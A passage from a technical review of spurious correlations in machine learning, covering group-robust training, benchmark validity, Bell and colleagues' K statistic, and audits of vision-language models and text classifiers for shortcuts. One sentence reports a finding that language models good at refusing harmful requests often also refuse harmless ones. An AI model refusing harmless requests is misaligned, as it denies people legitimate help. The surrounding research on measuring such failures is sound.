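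Improvement on omitted groups isn't guaranteed. ERM minimizes the average loss over all groups, so if that minimization is exact over the whole population, any other model that lowers the loss on some groups must raise it on at least one other. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ERM already minimizes the worst loss over the remaining groups or some group DRO solution for those groups does worse than ERM on the omitted one. Omitting a group doesn't always cause harm, as the CivilComments results show.

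The results on GRACE, a registry of heart patients, are harder to interpret. Mixup, which doesn't use groups in training, had a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% when Gourabathina and colleagues selected it by worst-class accuracy, 52.3% when they selected it by age group, and 88.3% when they knew all the groups. Its average accuracy fell from 94.5% to 77.1% when they selected by age. Selecting by accuracy on the worst age group shouldn't normally favour a model that is so much less accurate overall, so unstable training or some other difference between the runs may partly explain the drop.

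### Several shortcuts at once

In Alloula and colleagues' datasets, the second attribute isn't a shortcut, so ignoring it does limited harm. The risk is greater when both attributes predict the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, created UrbanCars to study this case. The background and the second object each match the car type in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

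Three accuracy gaps measure how far a model's accuracy falls below its average on data with the training proportions. The background gap is the drop on images where only the background contradicts the label, the object gap is the drop where only the object does, and the combined gap is the drop where both do. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, and a negative number means that accuracy rose.

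| Method | Annotations used | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Both, for selection only | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Group subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Group subsampling | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

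Training on groups defined by one shortcut increased reliance on the other. Balancing the backgrounds removes their association with the type of car, but the objects still match the car type 95% of the time, so the network relies more on the object, the only easy cue left. With annotations for both shortcuts, group DRO and subsampling reduced all three gaps.

Worst-group accuracy would probably not reveal this trade-off. With only the background annotations, group DRO reached 39.5% accuracy on images where both cues mislead, compared with 28.4% for ERM. Those images contain the hardest groups, so worst-group accuracy would probably improve even though the object gap had more than doubled.

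Balancing all the groups by subsampling also discards most of the training data. Each type of car has 4,000 training images, of which only 0.25%, or 10, contradict both shortcuts. Cutting all eight groups to the size of the smallest therefore leaves 80 images in total, which helps explain why subsampling had an average accuracy of only 71.1%, compared with 97.6% for ERM. Group DRO with both annotations reached 91.6%.

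The test groups are also fairly small. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports 500 test images, or about 125 for each of the three gaps. A difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance, but the increases in the table are much larger.

Methods that infer groups can have the same problem, because a network learns different shortcuts at different times. On balanced validation images, Li and colleagues found that ERM's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time after one pass through the training data, and the object 60.6% of the time. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. JTT's results therefore depended on when its first stage stopped. Stopping after one pass reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but raised the object gap to 13.3. After two passes, the gaps were 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively.

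The same study found a shortcut in ImageNet that no choice of groups based on existing annotations would have revealed. Many training images of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

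Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture, increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this increase amounts to three images and is weak evidence on its own. The UrbanCars results are stronger evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

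Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, with another classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, this reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the combined gap to 5.9, while average accuracy stayed at 96.7%. The method doesn't need annotations for each image, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist and how to alter them. For UrbanCars, that meant swapping backgrounds and objects between the two types of car, which directly breaks both correlations.

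### Subgroups hidden inside the labelled groups

A single label can cover several conditions. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier work on medical images, where a model can do well on a broad disease label while failing on a rare but clinically important subtype. Suppose 5% of the patients in a group have such a subtype, and a model detects the disease in 40% of them and 95% of the others. Its accuracy on the whole group is 92.3%, which hides the failure on the subtype. Finding that failure requires subtype annotations or a method that looks for groups automatically.

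Demographic categories can be too broad as well. Alloula and colleagues cite a study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. The relevant groups can also change over time. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants and vaccination created clinically important groups that hadn't existed when developers trained the earlier models.

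*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the group annotations in standard image benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations present. This could happen in Waterbirds, where the background labels distinguish only land from water, although each label covers two kinds of scene. If one kind of scene were a stronger cue than another, scores for the four usual groups would average over the difference.

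The examples within a labelled group can also change between training and use, which group DRO doesn't guard against. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested such changes by altering how they split minority groups between training and test sets, for example by bird species on Waterbirds. They report that leading methods failed badly under these shifts.

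Their own method extends group DRO by letting each group's distribution move a limited distance in the network's representation space. The permitted distance for group $g$ is

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $\epsilon$ is a constant that the developer chooses. On the usual Waterbirds training set, the 56 waterbirds on land get nearly eight times the allowance of the 3,498 landbirds on land. This makes sense because 56 images are less likely to represent all the birds in their group. The method still needs the original group annotations, however, and it can protect only against changes that the network's representation captures and the chosen distance allows.

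## Do the benchmarks agree? Analysis of published results

A developer choosing a mitigation method for a new dataset will probably look at which ones score best on existing benchmarks. This helps only if roughly the same methods score well on different benchmarks. Bell and colleagues tested this by correlating the worst-group accuracies of the same methods across pairs of benchmarks, using the published SubpopBench scores. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. DFR scored highest on Waterbirds and second lowest on NICO++.

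Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement in WILDS, but this is much weaker evidence because WILDS evaluated only four methods, according to Yang and colleagues. Correlations over so few methods are very imprecise. When Octadion and colleagues correlated worst-group accuracy with another score over three to five methods, six of their eight confidence intervals ran from about −1 to +1.

### How solid is the disagreement?

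Bell and colleagues used the SubpopBench scores for methods given attributes in both training and validation. The next table gives correlations recalculated from those scores and from the scores obtained without attributes.

| Pair | With attributes, 19 methods | Leaving out DFR | Without attributes, 17 methods | Leaving out DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
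| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.12 |

With 19 methods, the correlation of −0.15 between Waterbirds and NICO++ has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.57 to 0.33, so it could easily be zero. Its sign also depends on whether DFR is included, which makes it negative with attributes and positive without them. The correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is also sensitive to a single method, MMD, which scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but only 24.4% on CelebA. With attributes, leaving MMD out raises the correlation from 0.38 to 0.70.

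DFR scored 23.7% on NICO++ with attribute annotations and 38.0% without them, the highest score of any method in that setting. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because when Yang and colleagues ran DFR from 11 pretrained networks, its worst-group accuracy was lower with the annotations than without them for ten networks and the same for the other.

The way DFR balances its data may explain this. DFR refits the last layer on validation images, and NICO++ has only about 24 of these for each combination of class and context. If DFR cuts every combination to the size of the smallest, it must fit a layer for 60 classes on very few images. Without attributes, it balances only the classes, which would keep many more images. With attributes, DFR's average accuracy was 75.6%, against 84.5% for ERM, which supports the idea that DFR lacked data.

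The lowest worst-group accuracy on NICO++ seems to have a different cause. ReWeightCRT, a variant of classifier retraining that weights examples instead of resampling them, scored 23.3% on the worst group, while classifier retraining scored 43.3%. Their average accuracies were almost equal, at 85.0% and 85.2%. Because the 20-point gap barely affects the average over 17,483 test images, it probably comes from a few images in one small group.

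NICO++ has about 49 test images per group on average. Even with 50 images, a group's accuracy has a standard error of about 6.9 points when its true accuracy is 38%. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the methods is only 5.8 points. (Noise can't explain why the scores are so low, though. If a model were 84% accurate on every group and each group had 50 images, its lowest measured accuracy would be about 67%.)

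Bell and colleagues also ran the methods themselves, selecting models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In their runs, the best method on NICO++ was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. It scored 37.78%, compared with 35.56% for resampling and 33.33% for group DRO. Three runs per method would give these averages if each run scored either 40% or one third, and focal loss would then have beaten resampling because one more of its runs scored 40%. In the published SubpopBench scores, focal loss tied for 15th of 19 on the same dataset.

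Noise like this weakens the correlation between benchmarks even when they measure the same thing. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of two benchmarks, meaning the correlation each would have with an independent repeat of itself, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}.$$

Two benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would show a correlation of only 0.52 even if their true scores agreed perfectly. Interpreting the low correlations with NICO++ therefore requires knowing its reliability. The evidence supports the claim that agreement is weak, but not that success on Waterbirds predicts failure on NICO++.

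### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues went on to ask which benchmarks are worth trusting, and proposed three requirements.

The paper's first requirement is ERM failure, which means that a model trained with ERM, the standard method, must be clearly less accurate on some groups than on others. Otherwise, there is no gap for a mitigation method to reduce. The gap is measured by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, which is 12.65 points on Waterbirds but only 0.65 on ImageNet backgrounds, so ImageNet backgrounds fails the requirement.

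A shortcut isn't necessarily the cause of a large spread in accuracy between groups, since some groups may be harder or belong to a rare class. The spread also depends on the network. ERM reached 82.7% on the worst Waterbirds group when it started from the transformer pretrained on Instagram images, so better pretraining could eventually make Waterbirds fail this requirement without any change to its images.

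The second requirement, discriminative power, is that different methods must get different worst-group scores. The standard deviation of those scores across methods measures this, but noise also spreads scores out, so a benchmark that assigned scores at random would pass. On MetaShift, the standard deviation is 2.95 points. The scores are all consistent with a worst group of 65 test images. For a method with a true accuracy of 80%, accuracy measured on 65 images has a standard error of 5 points, which is larger than the spread between methods.

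The third requirement, convergent validity, comes from the social sciences. As used here, it means that a benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones. Testing this requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are.

### Measuring how much the spurious correlation matters

SubpopBench measures the strength of a spurious correlation by the mutual information between label and attribute, which depends only on how many examples each group has. It would stay the same if researchers replaced every Waterbirds background with noise but kept the labels, even though a network could no longer use the background. It would also stay the same if they replaced the birds with noise instead, which would leave the network only the background to learn from.

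Bell and colleagues wanted a measure that also reflects how easily the network learns the attribute and how easily it learns the label. They train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with each example's loss weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. The second model, $M_{RW}$, gains less from relying on the spurious correlation. Their statistic $K$ compares how well the two models predict the labels of the worst test group:

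$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{ERM})}.$$

The probability of all the labels in a group is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels, so its logarithm is a sum. Dividing by the number of images $n$ gives

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_{RW}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_{ERM}(y_i \mid x_i)\Big],$$

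which is the ERM model's average cross-entropy loss on the worst group minus the reweighted model's. (The published formula doesn't divide by $n$, but the reported values are far too small to be sums over hundreds of images.) For Waterbirds, $K$ is 1.32. That would result, for example, if the ERM model gave the correct label of every image in the worst group a probability of 20% and the reweighted model gave it 75%, since $\log(0.75/0.20) = 1.32$. When $K$ is zero, reweighting makes no difference, and when it is negative, reweighting makes the predictions worse.

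To check that $K$ behaves sensibly, Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets. Strengthening the correlation between label and attribute raised $K$ on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, adding noise to the birds raised it and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. They also built two new datasets:

- Citybirds uses the same procedure as Waterbirds, but with streets and city centres or farms and fields as the backgrounds.
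- Animals vs. Plants consists of photographs of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. A linear classifier using features from a pretrained ResNet-50 could not identify the continent better than chance, so the continent should be of little use as a shortcut.

Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants have the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so all three datasets have the same mutual information. $K$ is 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds, but 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants. This is good evidence that $K$ measures something that mutual information does not, because the expected result was known in advance.

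The choice of training method and settings has little effect on $K$. Replacing the reweighted model with a group DRO model gave values that correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and changing the learning rate or batch size gave correlations above 0.9. However, errors in the attribute annotations reduce $K$'s ability to detect a spurious correlation.

However, $K$ can also be high when class imbalance is the main problem, because weighting by group size corrects that too. CheXpert has a $K$ of 1.35, slightly higher than that of Waterbirds, even though its attributes, race and gender, are almost unrelated to the label. "Benefit from reweighting" would describe $K$ more accurately than Bell and colleagues' name for it, "task difficulty due to spurious correlation".

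### Which benchmarks pass

For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues plotted its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$ and fitted a straight line. The benchmark's convergent validity score is how far that line falls when the difference in $K$ grows by one.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM accuracy over groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy over methods | Convergent validity |
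|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
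| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

They conclude that ImageNet backgrounds fails all three requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but lack convergent validity. They treat the other benchmarks as valid, including NICO++, whose $K$ is −0.47. They set no numerical cutoffs, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement. For example, MetaShift passes on discriminative power and ImageNet backgrounds fails, though the two differ by less than one point.

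Animals vs. Plants shows why the first two requirements aren't enough. It has no usable shortcut, but ERM's accuracy varies by 6.47 points across its groups, probably because the dataset has the same rare groups and unbalanced classes as Waterbirds.

The convergent validity scores have three weaknesses. First, Waterbirds and Citybirds are near copies of each other. Each adds a point to the other's fit at zero difference in $K$, where strong agreement is almost guaranteed. This point makes the fitted line steeper, which may partly explain why these two benchmarks have the highest scores.

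A second weakness affects the scores for the text datasets. Bell and colleagues note that $K$ depends on the network, so values from BERT and from a ResNet aren't comparable. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only two benchmarks here that use BERT, and one pair isn't enough to fit a line, so their convergent validity scores must rest on comparisons with the image benchmarks. MultiNLI is also doubtful as a test of shortcuts, because knowing its attribute improves a guess at the label by less than five points. Bell and colleagues say they are criticizing its use for this purpose, not the dataset itself.

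Finally, benchmarks may agree because they share class imbalance rather than a similar kind of shortcut. The five with the highest convergent validity all have unbalanced classes, while MetaShift, ImageNet backgrounds and MultiNLI have balanced or nearly balanced classes. On unbalanced datasets, methods that rebalance the data tend to score well whatever the spurious attribute is. Animals vs. Plants counts against this explanation, because it has unbalanced classes but not high convergent validity.

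Based on $K$, a reasonable explanation for the weak agreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is that a spurious correlation is the main difficulty in Waterbirds but not in NICO++. This fits the classification by Yang and colleagues, who list NICO++ under class imbalance, attribute imbalance and unseen attributes, but not under spurious correlation. In a related theoretical interpretation, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the spurious features in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are simple and shift strongly, which favours methods that use groups. Subtler shifts involving many features, like those in DomainBed, may not favour these methods.

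Benchmarks for other kinds of robustness can also disagree. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) compared several robustness methods on corrupted photographs and on human preferences between chatbot answers. The best method depended on the dataset, the metric and the rule for selecting models, and the ranking even changed between types of image corruption.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

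Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate $K$ for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that did best there. They compared this with simply using the method with the best average, either over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (resampling).

The rules for selecting a method were tested on seven benchmarks and on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The Dollar Street task has 42 object classes, and its groups are geographic regions. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the method that each rule selects.

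| Dataset | Group DRO (all benchmarks) | Resampling (valid benchmarks) | Best method on the closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | **87.41%** | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | **74.21%** | 73.95% | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | **89.46%** | 88.16% | 88.52% | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | **71.09%** | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | **80.00%** | 72.31% | Colored MNIST |
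| NICO++ | 33.33% | **35.56%** | **35.56%** | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | **86.68%** | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | **59.25%** | NICO++ |
| **Mean** | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% | |

Bell and colleagues count five successes out of eight for the rule based on the closest benchmark. The success on NICO++ is a tie, because this rule and the next best one both select resampling. In the other four, the rule beats the next best by 0.19, 0.10, 1.11 and 0.44 points. If the worst group in CelebA is the 180 blond men in its test set, the margin there is one correct answer out of 540 over three runs.

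Resampling does slightly better than the closest-benchmark rule on average across the eight datasets. That result depends on MetaShift, where the rule scores 7.7 points lower, a difference of about five images in a group of 65. Without MetaShift, the closest-benchmark rule has the highest mean, at 71.8% against 71.2% for resampling. The experiment is too small to show which is better.

The experiment is also a poor test of the idea, because the closest benchmark often isn't close. CelebA's closest benchmark is CheXpert, and their $K$ values differ by more than one unit. MetaShift's closest is Colored MNIST, at a distance of 0.62, but NICO++ is at 0.65, so a slight change in $K$ could have led the rule to select a different benchmark. Only Waterbirds, Citybirds and CheXpert have a neighbour within 0.1. Among those three, the rule selected the best of the compared methods only for Waterbirds,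 where the closest benchmark was a near copy, which few developers will have for their own dataset.

The evidence for averaging over only the valid benchmarks is also weak. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, and one of the other three was CivilComments, where group DRO was ahead by 0.03 points. If the two methods were equally good, resampling would still win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time. The comparison has no confidence intervals or significance tests, which is common in this kind of research. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

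A more cautious recommendation is to choose a method that does well on many benchmarks. Bell and colleagues found that classifier retraining, reweighting, resampling and group DRO had high median worst-group accuracy that varied little between benchmarks. Most of these are simple methods that rebalance the data.

For Dollar Street, the low $K$ may be more useful than the method chosen with it. Earlier research had found that image classifiers are less accurate on photographs from non-Western regions. Bell and colleagues point out that the low $K$ suggests causes other than spurious correlations, so methods for mitigating those correlations may not be the right remedy. The 0.6-point gain over group DRO is also fragile, because the rule selected focal loss on the basis of a narrow lead on NICO++.

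### Judging benchmarks by other benchmarks

Testing convergent validity normally means comparing a new measure with one that researchers have already validated, but no spurious correlation benchmark has been validated in this way. If Waterbirds and CelebA are each judged valid because they agree with each other, both could share the same flaw. Bell and colleagues reduce this problem by first applying the other two requirements, which don't involve comparing benchmarks. However, those requirements can't distinguish a shortcut from class imbalance.

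In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks of capabilities and safety. They compared sets of benchmarks with the same intended subject, such as reasoning or bias, without treating any one benchmark as the standard. Benchmarks with the same scoring format often agreed more than benchmarks with the same subject. In a regression that included both factors, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138).

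They also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what they were built to measure. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as which of two people is strong, when the passage says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

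Shared design is a serious concern for Waterbirds and Citybirds, which use the same birds, pasting procedure and group sizes. Their agreement helps check $K$ but is weak evidence that either one predicts results on ordinary photographs. Very high agreement can also mean that a second benchmark adds almost no information. *BenchScope* (2026) treats a correlation of 0.96 between two language-model benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, as a sign of redundancy.

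Two benchmarks can both be valid even if their scores are negatively correlated. In the results from Desai and colleagues, models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Researchers designed the second kind of test to catch a failure that the first kind misses, so this disagreement is expected if both work.

Before comparing benchmarks, Desai and colleagues checked whether their model rankings matched those from an earlier study, HELM. On ten of the 14 shared benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.74. On the other four it was 0.25, apparently because of differences in how models formatted their answers, and they excluded those four. The spurious correlation benchmarks need a similar check. Group DRO scored 78.6% on Waterbirds in the published SubpopBench results and 84.79% when Bell and colleagues reran it,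 even though the published score had the advantage of model selection on the test set.

Researchers can get some evidence of a benchmark's validity from a single dataset, without checking whether it agrees with other benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the test set contains a shift that penalizes shortcuts. Researchers can also alter a dataset in a known way. If they remove the link between background and bird type from the Waterbirds training set but keep the same class imbalance, any advantage that a method gains from correcting the shortcut should disappear, and any advantage that remains must have another cause.

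## Audits of pretrained models and agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers had access to the training set and could count how often each background accompanied each label. An auditor of a model pretrained on web data usually can't, and so has to guess which associations the model learned and find a test set where relying on them produces errors. Without known training groups, the auditor also can't rebalance the training data or weight test scores by each group's share of it.

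Auditing a pretrained model with UrbanCars relies on a guess about its pretraining data. In the UrbanCars training set, backgrounds and objects usually match the type of car, but the model was not trained on that set. The test therefore exposes a shortcut only if pickup trucks also tend to appear with country roads and cows on the web. That is plausible, but the size of the association is unknown.

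### An audit of 194 vision-language models

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known. These models have an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a sedan car", and the model chooses the class whose prompt is closest to the image:

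$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The next table gives rank correlations across the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
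| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet, but not on the worst group in UrbanCars. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Nearly all the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.4%, which fits groups of 250 images. The standard error would then be at most about 3 points, too small for chance to explain a gap of over 55 points.

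The correlations are less certain than a sample of 194 models suggests, because many of the models are closely related. The figures for training data size come from at most 24 datasets, some of which produced models that barely work. Models trained on the smallest dataset averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars, so part of the correlation with data size probably reflects general competence.

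### Comparisons that change only the size

Larger models are often trained on better data too. To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differ only in size and compared every pair within each set, which gave 26 comparisons. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it was worse in 16, with an average loss of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

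These comparisons aren't independent, since a set of four models produces six of them. In a comparison of only the smallest and largest model in each set, the largest scored an average of 10.8 points lower on UrbanCars, with a standard error of about 5.5. In all five sets of SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, which share a training dataset, the largest model did worse than the smallest, by 19.5 points on average. Among the other six sets, the largest did better in four, the same in one and much worse in one. Increasing model size doesn't reliably improve this score, but the evidence that it lowers the score comes mostly from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models.

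The audit also attributes gains of up to 25 points to careful selection of training data. Models trained on a filtered dataset called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But DFNDR-2B also uses dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which comes from the same line of filtering work but has no reinforcement, averaged 62.8%. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, averaged 62.0%, the same as those trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered dataset of the same size. The networks differ between datasets, so none of these averages isolates the effect of filtering.

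### Prompts that favour one class

The wording of the prompts sets the balance between classes in a zero-shot classifier, because no training step does. Suppose a model scores each image by its similarity to the urban prompts minus its similarity to the country prompts. Whatever the background, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.28 for urban cars and −1.28 for country cars, so the model gets 90% of every group right. If a change of wording adds 1.28 to every score, accuracy rises to 99.5% on urban cars and falls to 50% on country cars. Worst-group accuracy drops by 40 points, although the model uses neither the background nor the second object.

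The UrbanCars prompts could easily have an effect like this. They describe urban cars as "compact", "sports" and "sedan" cars, and country cars as "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" cars. "A photo of a truck car" is an unusual phrase, and different text encoders may handle it differently. Some of the scores are erratic. One MetaCLIP2 model has a worst-group score of 46.1% in the version that takes 224-pixel images and 76.8% in the 378-pixel version. For a larger model with the same training data, the same increase in resolution lowers the score from 52.0% to 31.2%. A shift in the balance between classes could produce such swings, but confirming this would require the accuracy of each of the eight groups.

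Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 prompt templates. The correlation between model size and UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which would be statistically significant if the 194 models were independent. The correlation with training data size was 0.49. The general pattern held, but the claim that model size makes no difference to UrbanCars scores did not. Varying the templates does not show whether other words for the two classes would change the results.

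The audit attributes the falling correlation with size to the number of spurious attributes, which is one in CelebA and two in UrbanCars. But the two benchmarks also differ in their images, labels and prompts. With only one benchmark of each kind, any of these differences could be responsible.

A comparison within UrbanCars is more informative, because the images and prompts are of the same kind throughout.

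| What contradicts the type of car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

A misleading background hardly changes the correlation with model size, but a misleading object, such as a cow or traffic light, halves it. The type of misleading attribute therefore seems to matter more than the number of them. Larger models may recognize the object better and so be more affected by it.

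### Searching captions for unexpected associations

An auditor can search for associations instead of guessing them. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for doing this. It starts with a collection of images of one thing, such as people, and a query, such as "person". A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The audited model then ranks the images by how well they match the query. An object or description is suspicious if it appears much more or less often in the top-ranked images than in the whole collection.

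The captioner makes mistakes too. Suppose it mentions an item in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the item's frequency among the top images minus its frequency overall. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the observed difference has the right sign on average. But this requires the captioner to have the same error rates on the top images as on the rest. If 20% of the people in both sets wear a tie, and the captioner mentions 90% of the ties in the top images but only 60% overall, ties appear to be over-represented by 6 points.

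On FairFace, a dataset of faces, AIMv2 (one of the audited models) ranked images of Asian women, Asian men and smiling people too highly for the query "person". Their shares of the top images were 18.7, 16.9 and 12.3 points higher than their shares of the whole dataset. Parent and colleagues then tested the associations from FairFace on a second dataset of faces, and 14 of 15 had the same sign there. This is good evidence that the associations aren't specific to one set of photographs, although a consistent error by the captioner could also produce matching signs in both datasets.

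The other main result is that 16 of the extracted items predict whether an image would be in the top 5% with an average AUC of 0.93. The items are therefore related to the ranking, but the relation may not be spurious, since a model that ranks images for "jewelry" should respond to rings. On Waterbirds, the method often extracted words such as "water" and "forest" from the test images, which confirms only that the captions mention the backgrounds. A test of the shortcut would have to check whether water is over-represented among the images that a model ranks highest for "waterbird".

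### Removing a cue from the text

An association in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) tests separately for the association and for the model's use of it. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests are then used to keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

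The next step tests the classifier. A language model (GPT-4o) rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second one (Qwen3-32B) checks the result. If $y$ is the label associated with the pattern, $x$ the original text and $x'$ the edited one, the effect is the average of

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

A clear fall in the probability of $y$ counts as evidence that the classifier uses the pattern.

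On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and heavy word overlap between the two sentences. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used a pattern that combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. That pattern multiplies the odds of one label by ten, so an audit of the data alone would have listed it as a likely shortcut.

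Ravuru and Srivastava used sentiment classification as a control. Words such as "excellent" predict a positive review because they express the sentiment itself, and replacing one with a synonym shouldn't change the prediction much. They found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns they could check, and the average changes in probability were below one percentage point. This suggests that editing the text doesn't by itself produce false alarms, though the control used only BERT and one training run.

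In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The edits can still change other things, and when several patterns occur together, the method removes them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate the role of any one pattern. The search also can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, which are hard to write as code.

The discovered patterns can replace group annotations. On CivilComments, the search recovered six of the eight annotated identities, all but "male" and "female", without using the annotations. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups built from nine confirmed patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to a published result of 70.1% with human annotations. Using all ten discovered patterns gave 70.7%. Groups built from single words that passed the same statistical tests gave 68.2%, so most of the improvement doesn't require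 the more elaborate search.

### Multimodal language models

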